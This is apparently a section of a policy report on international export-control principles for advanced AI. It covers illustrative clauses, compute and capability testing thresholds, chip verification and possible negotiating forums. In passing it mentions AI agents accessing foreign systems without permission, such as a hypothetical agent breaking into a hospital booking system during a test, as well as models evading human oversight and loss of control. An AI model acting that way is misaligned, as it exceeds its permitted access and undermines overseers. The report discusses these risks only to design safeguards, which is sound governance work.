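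### An illustrative text

The eleven clauses below are illustrative. No government has proposed them, and their numbers are placeholders. Under these clauses, officials would still judge each transfer individually, because licensing offices already work that way. The idea of testing models comes from the conditional treaty.

> 1. Purpose. Participants will license transfers of advanced AI to prevent mass-casualty attacks, crippling attacks on essential services and loss of control over AI. They will apply the same rules to every destination.

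The promise to treat all destinations alike follows the Wassenaar Arrangement. Negotiators would have to decide what happens to participants' existing controls. The United States would probably insist on keeping its stricter rules on chip exports to China, and China would probably ask for their removal. The clause leaves this question open, which makes it easier to sign but less valuable to China.

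> 2. Items. These principles cover large orders of advanced AI chips, rented use of those chips, model weights, and access to a hosted model. Publishing weights counts as sending them to every destination. Scientific papers need no licence.

Like the American Diffusion Rule, this clause covers chips and weights, but it also covers hosted access and published weights. Including published weights departs from the usual exemption for anything in the public domain. Negotiators could shorten the text by leaving out hosted access, but each government would then decide for itself whether answering a prompt is an export.

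> 3. Threshold. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, counting those used to train any model it builds on, will submit the model for testing before any transfer. Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the test results under Annex A. The testing institute in the developer's country certifies the results, and any participant may ask for a second institute to repeat the test. A chip order needs a licence if it would give the buyer enough capacity to complete a training run of more than 10^25 operations within 100 days.

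The 10^25 figure comes from the EU's AI Act. Chip orders are tied to the same figure so that negotiators only have to agree on one number. Assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the clause's capacity threshold is about 46 million TPP, or 2,900 chips like Nvidia's H100. The clause counts all the capacity a buyer already has, so buyers cannot avoid it by splitting an order.

### How the two-stage trigger works

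The principles use compute to determine who must test, and the test results to determine what needs a licence. Scholefield and colleagues also use compute as an "initial filter", but under their treaty a bad result stops development.

Suppose Annex A contains two tests. In the exploit test, the model must write working attacks on recent flaws in well-tested software such as browsers. In the hardened-network test, it must take over a well-defended simulated company network. The leading closed models of mid-2026 could do a good deal of the exploit test, while the best open-weight models could not. The table shows what would follow from each result.

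| Result | Weights to a known recipient | Hosted access | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^25 operations | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Above 10^25, passes neither test | Notice to participants | No licence | Notice to participants |
| Passes the exploit test only | Licence with conditions | Licence, with a shared list of approved users | Licence after a 180-day wait |
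| Passes the hardened-network test | Presumption of denial | Licence for each named organisation | Presumption of denial |

The two stages save a great deal of work, but the agreement will miss every dangerous model that either stage misses. Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 20 are dangerous. The compute filter selects 50 models for testing, including 15 of the dangerous ones, and the tests identify 12 of those. Officials have tested 50 models instead of 1,000, but they have missed eight dangerous ones. Five used too little compute to be selected, and three scored too low on the tests to be identified. A better test would not catch the first five, because officials would not run it on them. Only a separate rule, such as a lower compute threshold for biological models, could catch those.

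Choosing the compute threshold would be hard. Scholefield and colleagues found that the thresholds in proposals for international agreements ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies agree to limits on development based partly on perplexity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. He did not propose a figure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, so the limit would not become outdated just because training got cheaper. But testers would need a sample of text that no developer had trained on, and further training can give a model dangerous skills without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

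The choice of certifier matters at least as much. Developers know best how to get good performance from their models, but they benefit from a low score. Government institutes have less to gain from one, though they may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect institutes to recognise each other's results. An American company is unlikely to hand its weights to a Chinese institute, or a Chinese company to an American one, so the second institute in clause 3 would probably have to belong to a country that both sides trust.

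At least one developer seems willing to accept outside testers in its own country. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026. He proposed independent tests, government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies. This is weak evidence about how a company would treat testers chosen by a rival government.

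Negotiators also have to decide who has the burden of proof when a test result is unclear. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement in which Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe, whereas Righetti expects that governments will have to show that it is dangerous. Showing danger is easier for cyberattack, where the tests resemble real attacks, so Annex A starts there. The developer has a reason to cooperate because it cannot transfer the model until testing ends, but the institute must reach a result within a fixed time.

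### Conditions and refusals

> 4. Conditions of supply. Before a licensed transfer, the recipient will agree to:
>
> (a) protect weights and chips to the level in Annex B;
>
> (b) check who its own customers are and what they intend to do;
>
> (c) report serious incidents within 72 hours, including theft of weights and unauthorised actions by a model, whether or not they cause physical damage; and
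>
> (d) obtain the supplier government's consent before passing on the item or any model built from it.

Negotiators could copy the nuclear rule that a buyer's security must match the supplier's, but this might achieve little for model weights if the supplier is poorly protected. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from the American research institute RAND. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while levels 4 and 5 are meant for attacks by states. In September 2024, he judged that no AI company had reached level 3. Negotiators could require a fixed level instead, but suppliers may then have to improve their own security before they can ask anything of a buyer.

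Some governments have already accepted the general aim, but they would still have to agree on a risk threshold for export controls. In November 2026 the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to protect sensitive AI technology and infrastructure, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026).

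Customer checks are modelled on those in banking. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal by Egan and Heim that cloud companies collect details of each customer's business, staff and plans, and report customers who match a profile the government considers high-risk. An American profile would presumably include links to the Chinese military. Principles that are supposed to treat all destinations alike cannot include such a profile, so participants would need a shared profile based on conduct, such as hiding who owns the company.

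The phrase about physical damage in (c) comes from European experience. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes an incident that the EU's definition of a "serious incident" would not have covered, because it caused no physical damage. The European Commission has since said in guidelines that the term also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Participants could also reuse reports that developers already have to make. Tam notes in *United States* that California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026.

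Retransfer consent comes from the nuclear guidelines. The hard part is defining when one model is "built from" another. A version of the licensed model that the recipient trained further clearly counts. But the recipient could also train a new model on the licensed model's outputs, and negotiators would have to add wording to cover that.

> 5. Presumption of denial. Participants will refuse to license the weights of a model that passes the hardened-network test. They may make rare exceptions, but only after giving all other participants their reasons.

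The presumption comes from the missile regime, and the duty to give reasons responds to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India. Some authors would also set this higher line by compute. Scholefield and colleagues report that a treaty proposed by Bilge would prohibit models trained with more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Belfield puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25. A ban at that level would cover almost any model trained with more compute than GPT-4, whatever it could do.

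> 6. Catch-all. A transfer below every threshold needs a licence if the exporter knows, or its government has told it, that the recipient intends to cause one of the harms in clause 1.

This follows the EU's rule on unlisted items. Negotiators could extend it to exporters who only have grounds for suspicion. That would catch more dangerous buyers, but cautious companies might refuse customers because of their nationality.

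> 7. Refusals. A participant that refuses a licence will tell the others within 30 days. For three years, no other participant will approve essentially the same transfer without consulting the one that refused.

Buyers refused by Australia Group members are usually in countries outside the group. In an agreement that included the United States and China, the refused buyer might be a Chinese company, and the American notice of refusal would go to the Chinese government. The notice could reveal what American intelligence knew about the company. The United States could withhold such notices from China, but China would then have little reason to share its own refusals. Rivals would probably accept no more than a short notice that identifies the item and the buyer, with reasons available on request.

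### Access, withdrawal and revision

> 8. Access. Participants will not use these principles to hinder the peaceful use of AI. They will keep a shared list of safety researchers and of organisations that defend essential services, and will decide within 30 days on a listed organisation's request for hosted access.

*International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) suggests a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that would give states that accept limits a right to use the most advanced systems for public services and economic development. Clause 8 is weaker because it promises a decision rather than a right, and countries that mainly buy AI would want more. Giving defenders priority has some support in the United States, where Third Way's *Check Before Launch* recommends that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get new models first.

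Suppliers might eventually offer buyers a less dangerous kind of chip. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed chips that can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Wesley Holliday, one of them, told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that manufacturers could also restrict the chips to approved models. The researchers want these chips as part of a ten-year halt to training, but a more modest agreement could also use them, for example by letting a hospital network that only wants to run a model buy them under a lighter licence. The restriction to approved models would be important, because someone could do harm by running thousands of copies of a dangerous model without ever training one.

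> 9. Withdrawal. A participant will give 30 days' notice before ordering a supplier to end licensed access. In an emergency, it may suspend access immediately for up to 14 days, but it will limit the suspension as far as possible to the users and functions of concern. To renew the suspension, it will give the affected governments written reasons.

No older regime has a rule quite like this, because a supplier cannot switch off a reactor from abroad. The need for one became clear in June 2026, when two American models became unavailable worldwide for 18 days, by Rasser's count. Clause 9 would have required the US government to justify itself to other governments on 26 June, after 14 days. Third Way similarly recommends that any decision to block a model have a time limit and be as reversible as possible.

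According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the administration also asked OpenAI that month to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. The clause would not cover that request, because it was not an order and nobody had access that could be withdrawn. Governments are unlikely to accept notice periods for informal requests, so importing countries would remain exposed to them.

> 10. Review. Participants will review Annex A every six months. A test stays in force until they agree on a replacement. The number of operations in clause 3 falls by two-thirds each year unless all participants agree otherwise.

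Others have suggested very different timetables. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal for an annual meeting in Geneva and another for revisions every couple of months. A six-month interval roughly matches the pace of competition. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. If reviews were only annual, a test pegged to the level of the best American models could become outdated before the next one.

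The automatic reduction assumes that training becomes three times as efficient each year. After three years, the line would fall from 10^25 to about 3.7 × 10^23 operations, and a chip order would need a licence at about 110 H100s instead of 2,900. Licensing offices might not cope with that many applications. Negotiators could set a floor for chip orders and accept that some buyers below it could train models that need testing. Or they could let officials change the threshold without a new agreement. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the European Commission can revise the EU's threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament, but rival governments would find it much harder to delegate that decision.

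> 11. Status. These principles are a political commitment. Each participant will put them into its own law within a year. Any state that does so may join.

Under supplier regimes, companies have duties only through national law. Baker notes that a treaty could instead impose duties directly on companies, though few treaties do. He also recommends that a small group of states open its agreement to all others. He cites the 1990 chemical weapons accord between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included a pledge to work towards a global ban. That ban followed in 1993.

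Governments are divided on how binding an AI agreement should be. At the UN in September 2026, Britain proposed global principles, Türkiye a convention and Singapore a framework convention, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Foreign Affairs essay republished in Greek, Trager (2026) sees little hope at present that the United States and China will accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He suggests a new international standards body as a realistic step for now.

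### Two wordings of one clause

Clause 5 depends on a test that participants would have to describe in an annex, and negotiations could easily break down over it. A chair who wanted a quick agreement might offer this instead:

> Participants will exercise particular restraint in transferring models that could contribute significantly to catastrophic harm.

The precise version would read:

> Participants will refuse to license the weights of any model that takes over the network described in Annex A in at least 5 of 20 attempts.

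Almost any government could sign a vague version of the principles. American officials could tell Congress that it covers Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese officials could say that it covers American models used by the US military. It would also still apply after unforeseen changes in technology.

An exporter applying for a licence cannot tell from the wording whether its model is covered. One government might refuse a sale that another approves, and both could truthfully claim to have shown restraint. The company that lost the sale would then press its own government to be more lenient. If one government accused the other of breaking the agreement, no test could settle the dispute.

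Presidents Trump and Xi recently reached an understanding of this kind in Shenzhen, agreeing that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. They still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. The understanding may be a useful start, but neither side could yet show that the other had broken it.

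A precise threshold also has drawbacks. A model with a true success rate of 25% would cross this threshold in about 59% of tests, so its licence would depend largely on luck. Developers would also know exactly which result to avoid.

Governments can sign vague terms and define them later, as the Zangger Committee did with "especially designed or prepared". This works if someone has the authority to settle the meaning. The European Commission could widen the meaning of "serious incident" through guidelines because it alone enforces the rules that use the term. A group that decides by consensus would need every member's agreement to do the same, including the members that had wanted vague terms. A reasonable compromise is to sign the vague sentence with a date on which it lapses unless participants have agreed on the annex.

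### Three cases

#### A large chip order

A data-centre company in a Gulf state that has not joined the agreement orders 30,000 chips like the H100 from an American supplier. Under the assumptions used for clause 3, the chips could carry out 10^25 operations in about 10 days. The order is about ten times the threshold, so it needs a licence. Because clause 5 does not apply to chips, American officials judge the case on its merits.

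They check for earlier refusals and find none, then ask the company to accept the conditions in clause 4 and its government to allow inspections. Belfield expected that Gulf states might resent such demands, and this government could reasonably object to rules it had no part in writing. It might be more willing to agree if the supplier also offered it access under clause 8.

Once the chips arrive, officials can check them without visiting every rack. If 5% of the chips are missing, a random check of 60 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% are missing, officials need to check about 300 for the same chance. They can also test a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away.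 The operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer unless someone has copied the secret key the chip uses to answer.

The company plans to rent out most of its capacity. It needs consent under clause 4(d) to give any one customer, including the customer's affiliates, more than 46 million TPP. This limit is nearly four times the one in the American rule of November 2026, but it applies to customers from every country. Washington would probably keep its own lower limit for Chinese companies. Officials can't tell from either limit what a customer will train, so they could make testing under clause 3 a condition for any large model trained on the chips.

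#### A foreign bank

A Brazilian bank wants to use an American model to find flaws in its own payment software. The model passes the exploit test but not the hardened-network test, so hosted access needs a licence.

The Brazilian government nominates the bank for the shared list as a defender of essential services. American officials have 30 days to decide. The licence covers the bank's approved staff whatever their nationality, which avoids the problem that shut down two models in June. In return, the bank uses the model only on systems it owns and reports any serious incident. The provider monitors the traffic and can cut off one misused account without closing the service to the whole bank.

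The request becomes harder to approve if the bank wants the weights on its own servers, perhaps because its customers' data must stay in Brazil. The bank would then have to meet the security level in Annex B, which even a well-run bank might fail to do. The provider could instead run the model in a Brazilian data centre that it controls. This would also need a licence, because the weights would still cross a border, but the provider could still monitor and withdraw access.

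If the provider later improves the model and the new version passes the hardened-network test, the bank can keep using the old version while officials consider a licence for the new one. Without that rule, the update could leave the bank with no model.

#### Publishing the weights

A developer in a participating country has trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and wants to publish it. The institute tests the model without safeguards and after some further training, because anyone who downloads the weights can make both changes. The model passes only the exploit test.

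The conditions in clause 4 don't work here, because nobody can check the security of unknown recipients or get consent before they pass on a file. The government must therefore either allow or refuse publication. As a compromise, the draft requires a 180-day wait, during which defenders get hosted access and fix what they can. Officials then decide whether to license publication. A second institute should repeat the test before they decide, because they cannot undo publication.

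If China is outside the agreement, the 180-day wait may do more harm than good. ChinaTalk estimates that a Chinese developer could match a leading American model within about seven months and publish the weights itself. Defenders would gain 180 days, but the developer that followed the rules might lose its users to one that wasn't bound by them. If China joins the agreement, both developers have to wait.

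A developer could also avoid the clause by stopping training at 9 × 10^24 operations, because the model would then need no test. Negotiators could respond by setting a lower compute threshold for publication than for other transfers, perhaps 10^24. More developers would then have to pay for tests, but only those that wanted to publish a model, which is irreversible.

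## Where the principles could be negotiated, and with whom

The governments that have to agree on export-control principles vary by item. A chip threshold needs agreement from the United States and the places that make advanced chips or the machines for printing them, chiefly Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A threshold for model weights needs agreement from the United States and China, whose companies train almost all the leading models. Rules on hosted access affect every country that buys it. No existing forum includes all these governments, though the United Nations comes closest, with Taiwan not a member.

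The table compares six possible forums, two of which this report has not yet introduced. Pax Silica, an American-led declaration that its first signatories adopted in December 2025, aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and computing power. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a series of meetings that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | What would probably block a text |
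|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states, including Russia but not China | Consensus | A Russian veto |
| New supplier group | Allied producers of key technology | Founders would choose | Disagreement over sales to China |
| G7 | The United States, Canada, Japan and four European states, with the EU | Consensus | American reluctance to share control over access |
| Pax Silica | The United States and its partners in chip supply | Voluntary commitments | Members' differing ties with China |
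| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Both must agree | The dispute over American chip controls |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Co-chairs write a summary | American opposition to global regulation |

### Forums for suppliers

The Wassenaar Arrangement already has control lists, technical experts and members with working licensing offices, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. But Russia has been vetoing new entries and has no obvious reason to make an exception for AI. Even a unanimous text would not bind China, whose companies publish the strongest open-weight models. The arrangement is probably more useful for technical discussion than for adopting a text, as it was with quantum computers.

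Wolf, the former US export-control official, would keep the old regimes and add a new one for close allies that produce the most important technologies. Its mandate would go beyond weapons of mass destruction to other shared security concerns. The founders could leave Russia out and make decisions faster, for example by letting most members adopt a control while the rest opt out. So far, allies have mostly coordinated by writing similar national rules. A wider mandate would make it easier to use the group to hold China back, so China would have less reason to believe a promise to treat all destinations alike.

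The governments of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, have done something similar before, when they founded the missile regime. Their leaders met at Evian in France on 15 June 2026, three days after the United States ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners using two of its models. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), the order led them to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences. In their joint statement, the leaders promised less, asking finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how the leading models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

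Whether the trusted partners are countries or companies matters a good deal. A list of countries would admit a careless French firm and exclude a well-run Brazilian bank. If the list names companies, someone has to vet each one, and the United States would presumably insist on doing so. The United States withdrew the order about two weeks after the summit, which removed most of the urgency, and the G7 does not appear to have adopted a scheme since. Such a scheme would settle who gets access but not which models need a licence.

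Pax Silica's membership is more useful for controlling chips. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The signatories want to cooperate on supply chains and keep sensitive technology away from countries of concern, but their declaration does not specify when a transfer needs a licence. The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 has a similar aim.

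Countries that chips pass through matter as well as those that make them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing in December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). According to the same report, Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore, is suspected of diverting restricted chips to China. A supplier group that included only chip-making countries would therefore need help from countries like Singapore, which is one reason to prefer Pax Silica's membership to the G7's.

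Requiring consensus makes agreement harder in a larger group. If each member has a 5% chance of objecting to a text, independently of the others, a group of seven would adopt it about 70% of the time and a group of 42 about 12% of the time. But two governments that each have a 65% chance of objecting, again independently, would also adopt it only about 12% of the time. A small forum may therefore also struggle to agree, especially if its members are the United States and China.

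### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China discussed AI in September 2026 during a round of trade talks. China's Ministry of Commerce called this the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments said they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

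ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the next exchange between the United States and China would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council as saying "in November 2026". The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that the two sides had agreed to meet again in the fourth quarter and had since confirmed 27 November as the date.

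As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that this meeting took place. Officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting to December, still within the fourth quarter. The United States might also count the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November as the promised exchange, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue. In any case, the dialogue has produced no public text that negotiators could build on.

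The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on military AI is not in writing either. Bessent announced it in a television interview, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a broader account of what Xi said, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes. In that account, the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". This would include the loss-of-control risks that an export agreement might cover, but it does not commit either government to anything specific.

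Bessent's plans for the dialogue are more relevant to exports. In a speech on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. They could hardly agree on a capability threshold without such an exchange, because each would need to know how the other had arrived at a score. The exchange itself would not require them to agree on a threshold.

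### A threshold for reporting incidents

The incident channel needs a threshold too. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

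Triolo suggests that one likely trigger for a report is an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's booking system during a test but damaged nothing, the American government would have to report it under Triolo's trigger, but probably not under Chan's.

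Governments should find it easier to agree on this threshold than on one for exports, because crossing it would require them to send a message rather than give up a sale. It would also let them practice defining an AI danger together and checking whether the other side applies the definition honestly. But a government may not want to report an incident that reveals what its best models can do. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

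Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, expects less of the relationship. He thinks the limited results of September may already be close to the most it can support, though he sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks. If he is right, the governments can realistically aim for the incident channel for now, but not for shared export thresholds.

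### Negotiating AI alongside trade

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead both the AI dialogue and the trade talks, so they can exchange concessions across subjects, such as a tariff cut for a commitment on testing. This arrangement also means the two sides meet often. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A six-monthly review of an AI test could easily fit into that calendar.

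A trade dispute could stop the AI talks. When Bessent and He spoke on 6 November, China expressed serious concern about recent American trade restrictions, according to Xinhua. Ten days later the United States announced its rule on remote access to chips. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that progress is easier on agricultural trade than on AI or chip controls. Leaders who want quick results from a summit may therefore leave the AI thresholds for later.

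Bessent also does not control American export licences, which the Commerce Department issues under Howard Lutnick. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Bessent had said he was frustrated by the department's delays in restricting some Nvidia chips. He later played down the disagreement, saying that officials were all committed to following Trump's instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China would still want to know that any threshold it agreed with the Treasury would bind the Commerce Department.

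### The United Nations

The UN's Global Dialogue is open to every member state, but it was not set up to negotiate export controls. The General Assembly planned meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. It limited the dialogue to non-military AI and asked the co-chairs to summarise the discussion. A separate panel of 40 scientists reports on the evidence. The panel may be more useful than the dialogue for an export agreement, since rival states might accept its account of what AI models can do more readily than each other's.

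A UN negotiation would probably also produce a different kind of text, because most member states buy advanced technology rather than supply it and would want a right of access at least as strong as any duty to refuse a sale. China's resolutions on peaceful technology have won growing support at the UN. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The General Assembly could adopt principles over his objection, but its resolutions would not oblige the United States to license any exports.

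### What became of the Seoul pledge

Governments have already tried to agree on risk thresholds for AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work towards shared thresholds for severe risks from the most advanced models. Their examples included models that could meaningfully help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight. The United States joined the statement, but China, which also attended the summit, did not join.

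The ministers meant to continue the work before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The pledge seems to have produced no shared threshold since then. The companies that made a parallel promise in Seoul got further, because several of them published their own thresholds. Even the EU's 2025 code of practice for developers calls for each company to define its own levels of risk.

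The Seoul pledge was a promise to keep talking, and no permanent body was responsible for carrying it out. France, the next host, could choose a different agenda, and it put more emphasis on investment and the benefits of AI. The Zangger Committee was much better organized for its task of defining nuclear equipment, with a chairman, a fixed membership and one treaty phrase to interpret. The Seoul ministers had also chosen to start with risk thresholds, which are harder to agree on than test results.

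### What governments say they want

#### The United States

American officials want to reduce the danger from AI and keep their lead. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. This and his opposition to global regulation suggest that a narrow agreement with China has a better chance in Washington than a UN text.

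Trump's statements on chips are mainly about the US lead over China. He has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. A threshold based on danger would not loosen for that reason, because a chip is no less powerful once a faster one comes out. Bessent says the older H200 is the most advanced chip that China can currently buy with a licence, and Chinese companies have ordered few of them.

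#### China

China objects to what it considers the abuse of export controls, but it also uses them. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers goods, technology, services and related data. The law allows reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to harm China's security or interests. After the American rule of November 2026, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. On 4 December, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against a "technological iron curtain".

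According to A News, Beijing has also proposed restricting exports of domestic AI tools that can hack and that were trained on sensitive data. Hacking ability is a capability trigger, much like the cyber tests in the illustrative text, so this may be the most promising overlap between the two countries' approaches. The proposal's scope depends partly on whether a tool must meet both conditions. If it must, a strong hacking model trained only on public data would not need a licence.

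The proposal is also in tension with China's support for open models. On 2 December another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that Beijing promotes open-source innovation and access to technology, according to News' *China vows deeper global economic integration, common development* (2026). A control on hacking tools that excluded published weights would fit that policy but would do little to keep such tools from attackers. If the control covered published weights, China would have accepted one of the most difficult clauses in the illustrative text before negotiations began.

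#### Chip-making allies and Europe

Chip-making allies depend on the United States for security but also sell a great deal to China. One example is the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited Beijing on 25 November. According to the Hong Kong outlet HK01, he called China one of the Netherlands' most important partners and spoke in favour of free trade, and the two sides promised to work closely together on AI. Ministers say such things on most visits, so this is weak evidence of how the Dutch would vote on a control. But a government with these interests would find it easier to defend a rule based on a specific danger than one that singles out China.

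European leaders are also worried about losing access to American models. At Evian, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best ones. She also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. The EU would therefore probably accept controls that treated it as a trusted user, though it is also trying to reduce its dependence by building its own computing centres. Britain seems to want a wider agreement, since it proposed global principles at the UN in September.

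#### Countries without leading developers

Many countries that do not develop the most advanced models host data centres, and without their cooperation suppliers would have trouble checking where chips are and who is renting them. HeadTopics reports that the November rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would have an advantage over a Malaysian one. Governments in this position have reason to ask for equal treatment and a part in writing the rules. Singapore's proposal at the UN for a framework convention would give them that part.

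### Three possible sequences

#### Suppliers first

The United States and its allies could agree on principles among themselves and invite others to join later. The nuclear suppliers started this way, with seven governments meeting privately in London. A small group could probably move fastest on chips, because its members already control the supply and have offices that license exports. It could also try out security conditions on sales between allies before asking anyone else to accept them.

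If the suppliers form a group without China, Chinese companies could go on publishing model weights, which would undermine any capability threshold within months. China would also probably see the group as another attempt to hold it back. Countries sometimes accept rules that others wrote, as China did when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But the main incentive the suppliers can offer China, access to better chips, may be weakening. A News reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

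Suppliers who start alone could keep Chinese membership possible by stating what any country must do to qualify. They would have to be willing to admit China if it met those conditions. The American rule of November 2026 suggests the opposite, because it applies to companies according to where their parent company is based.

#### Washington and Beijing first

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the developers of nearly all the strongest models, both closed and open. Other suppliers would have little reason to hold out once the two largest had accepted the same limits. The 1990 chemical weapons accord between the United States and the Soviet Union shows that two rivals can prepare the way for a wider treaty. However, both countries had already decided to give up most of their stocks by then, while the United States and China are still trying to build better AI.

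Washington and Beijing would probably begin with vague wording, as they did on military AI. The talks would also depend on relations between the two leaders, so a cancelled summit could end them. Allies might object if Washington offered Beijing easier access to chips that Dutch, Japanese, South Korean or Taiwanese companies help to make. Buyers would receive a finished text from the two countries they most depend on. But starting with bilateral talks is the only sequence that would show early whether Beijing has enough reason to accept any limits.

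#### A universal forum first

Starting at the UN would have advantages for an agreement that has to last for decades. It would give buyers an early say and make it harder to call the suppliers a cartel. Negotiators could combine limits on dangerous transfers with a promise of access, as the NPT did for nuclear energy. A widely accepted text would also make it harder for smugglers to find a country with no rules.

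The Global Dialogue's pace is a serious problem for any specific threshold. If it meets once a year and open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, anyone could download the equivalent of today's best closed model before the next meeting. A universal forum could still agree on the purpose of controls and on a right of access, and leave the tests to a smaller group. It would have little help from the United States, at least under Trump.

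#### Combining them

Governments can pursue more than one of these at once. The United States and China could start with the incident threshold and with methods for testing models, which they have already said they will discuss. Meanwhile, supplier states could agree on how buyers must protect chips and weights, since they need such conditions whether or not China joins. Neither group would have to wait for the other, and each could submit its results to the UN's scientific panel for comment.

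Negotiating with both suppliers and China would work only if the two efforts stay compatible. If suppliers write conditions that no Chinese buyer can meet, China will have less reason to share its test methods. If Washington gives up those conditions in a trade deal, its allies will have less reason to enforce them. The meeting in Miami could be an early sign of whether the US-China talks are serious. A written definition of a reportable incident would be a small result, but it would be the first AI threshold the two governments had set together.

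## Whether export controls are a good place to start

Governments could open negotiations on AI with exports, but they could also start with accidents, testing or the pace of development. The argument for exports makes five claims:

1. Some transfers would endanger every major state.
2. A few suppliers control the items that matter.
3. Governments already have licensing laws that they can apply.
4. They can check compliance well enough.
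5. An agreement on exports would make a wider one easier.

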